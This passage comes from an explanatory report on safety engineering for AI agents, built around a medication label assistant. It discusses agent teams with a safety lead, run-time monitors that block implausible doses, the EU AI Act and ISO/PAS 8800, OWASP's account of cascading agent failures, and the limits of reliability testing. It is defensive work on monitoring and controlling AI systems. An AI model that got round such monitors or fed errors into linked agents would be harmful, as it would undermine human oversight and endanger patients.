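|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 74% |
| Team with a designated safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and specification | 31.8 | 12.0 | 62% |

Runs in which agents tested the program may have differed in other ways, so the adjustment does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap. The safety lead is stronger evidence because the researchers added it deliberately, and testing then became more common. The written specification seems to work differently, by making each agent more cautious about its own part. On the news task, the three behaviours explained much less of the gap.

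Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. The lead was responsible for the finished system and could change any part of it. In a label system with separate agents for reading, calculating and record-keeping, the equivalent of the lead would be one agent that compares the final volume with the original photograph and can block that volume. That agent would still need independent evidence.

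### A simple controller in reserve

*Run-time assurance* allows engineers to use a complex controller that they cannot fully verify. A monitor checks the controller's next action, and a much simpler backup takes over if that action would take the system outside its safe range. Engineers verify only the monitor, the backup and the switching mechanism. Some F-16 fighters have such a system, which pulls the aircraft up if it is about to fly into the ground and the pilot does not react.

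A system has to switch to its backup while the backup can still succeed. With its braking limits and a speed of 20 metres per second, the Uber car in Tempe would have had to switch at least 42 metres from the obstacle. The Volvo braking system that Uber had switched off would have been a partial backup, because it did not depend on Uber's classification of the object.

For the label assistant, the backup can be as simple as showing no volume and calling a pharmacist. The monitor could be a few lines of ordinary code:

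1. Take the ordered dose from the prescription system.
2. Take the concentration from the barcode database.
3. Divide the first by the second.
4. Release the assistant's answer only if it is within 5% of the result.

In the example, the monitor calculates 20 mL, compares this with the proposed 2 mL and blocks the answer. It can do this only because the concentration comes from a source other than the assistant's own reading.

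For vials with a reliable barcode, this monitor probably makes the assistant unnecessary for calculating doses. Run-time assurance also needs a definition of safety simple enough for a small program to check, which exists for a safe volume but not for a sound description of an X-ray. The practice therefore suits the few actions at the end of a task better than the open-ended reasoning that leads to them.

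### What law and standards ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans.

The article also has a rule on feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the input for later operations, but it applies only to systems that "continue to learn" after they go on the market. A model with fixed weights does not learn in the usual technical sense when it rereads its own mistake within one task. Saved notes are harder to classify, because developers increasingly use memory to adapt agents without retraining them (Sotiropoulos, 2026, *Agentic Security*), and a regulator could argue that this is learning. The general duty of resilience covers both cases but does not specify what a developer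 must do. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also find shortcomings in the article's provisions on robustness.

These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. National Law Review gives medical devices as an example of the second group, so the later date would apply to the label assistant if it counts as a high-risk device. In general, a system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

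Car makers have more specific guidance. In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification for AI in road vehicles. It extends two older standards, one for faults in electronic systems and one for hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a sensor reaches its limits. The failure-mode table and STPA differ in a similar way. ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover medicines, but it addresses AI outputs that are wrong even though nothing has broken, like the one in the label example.

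OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, includes cascading failures in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* (2025). Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, defines a cascading failure as a single fault or malicious event that spreads through linked agents and does more harm as each agent acts on it. In his example, one of an organisation's agents mistakes harmless network traffic for an attack, and other agents accept the alert and shut down services, causing an outage.

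His advice for agents in general includes validating information before storing it in memory, logging where it came from, limiting how fast agents can act, and separating them into groups. Most of these measures are meant to stop attackers, but a misread label would spread in the same way. Limiting agents' speed would give staff time to notice the error, and separating them could keep a wrong note on one ward from reaching the others.

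### How much evidence comes from multimodal AI

Researchers have tried only some of these practices on models that work with images.

| Practice | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Keeping the original image | Tests of multimodal memory, in which stored images preserved details that captions lost |
| Combining different models | Tests on models that answer questions about pictures, with small gains |
| Checking each reasoning step | Tests on multimodal models, in which the checkers missed many errors |
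| Supplying the correct value from outside | One small text model on an artificial task |
| Making one agent responsible for safety | Teams of Claude agents that write code and business proposals |
| Failure-mode tables, STPA, recorded check status, saved states, plausibility limits, run-time assurance | Mainly analogy with aircraft, vehicles and industrial plants |

Among safety engineering practices, barriers at the end of a task carry over most directly to AI systems. A program that blocks an implausible dose works the same way whether a person, a formula or an AI model proposed the dose. A table of failure modes carries over less well, because a general-purpose model can fail in ways that nobody thought to list.

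Much of safety engineering depends on failure rates, which are hard to establish for AI models. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, made this argument about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If a system passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. To establish a rate of less than one failure per billion hours, a common target for catastrophic failures in airliners, engineers would need three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years.

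Engineers also cannot establish a very low failure rate by measuring two unreliable checks separately and multiplying their failure rates. Multiplying assumes that the checks fail independently, and Butler and Finelli point out that testing cannot confirm independence at such low rates. Even showing that two label checks together miss less than 1% of errors would take about 300 known errors, with none missed by both checks. If the assistant misreads one label in a hundred, the hospital would have to examine about 30,000 labels to find that many errors.

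The objection is much less serious for a narrow task with a modest target. If a hospital photographed 3,000 of its own vials and the assistant read them all correctly, the misreading rate would probably be below one in a thousand. That result would apply only to similar vials, cameras and lighting, and only to the model version tested, so the hospital would have to repeat the test after an update. The hospital could block any dose that doesn't match the barcode without estimating how often the model misreads labels, but it would still need to know how often the database is wrong.
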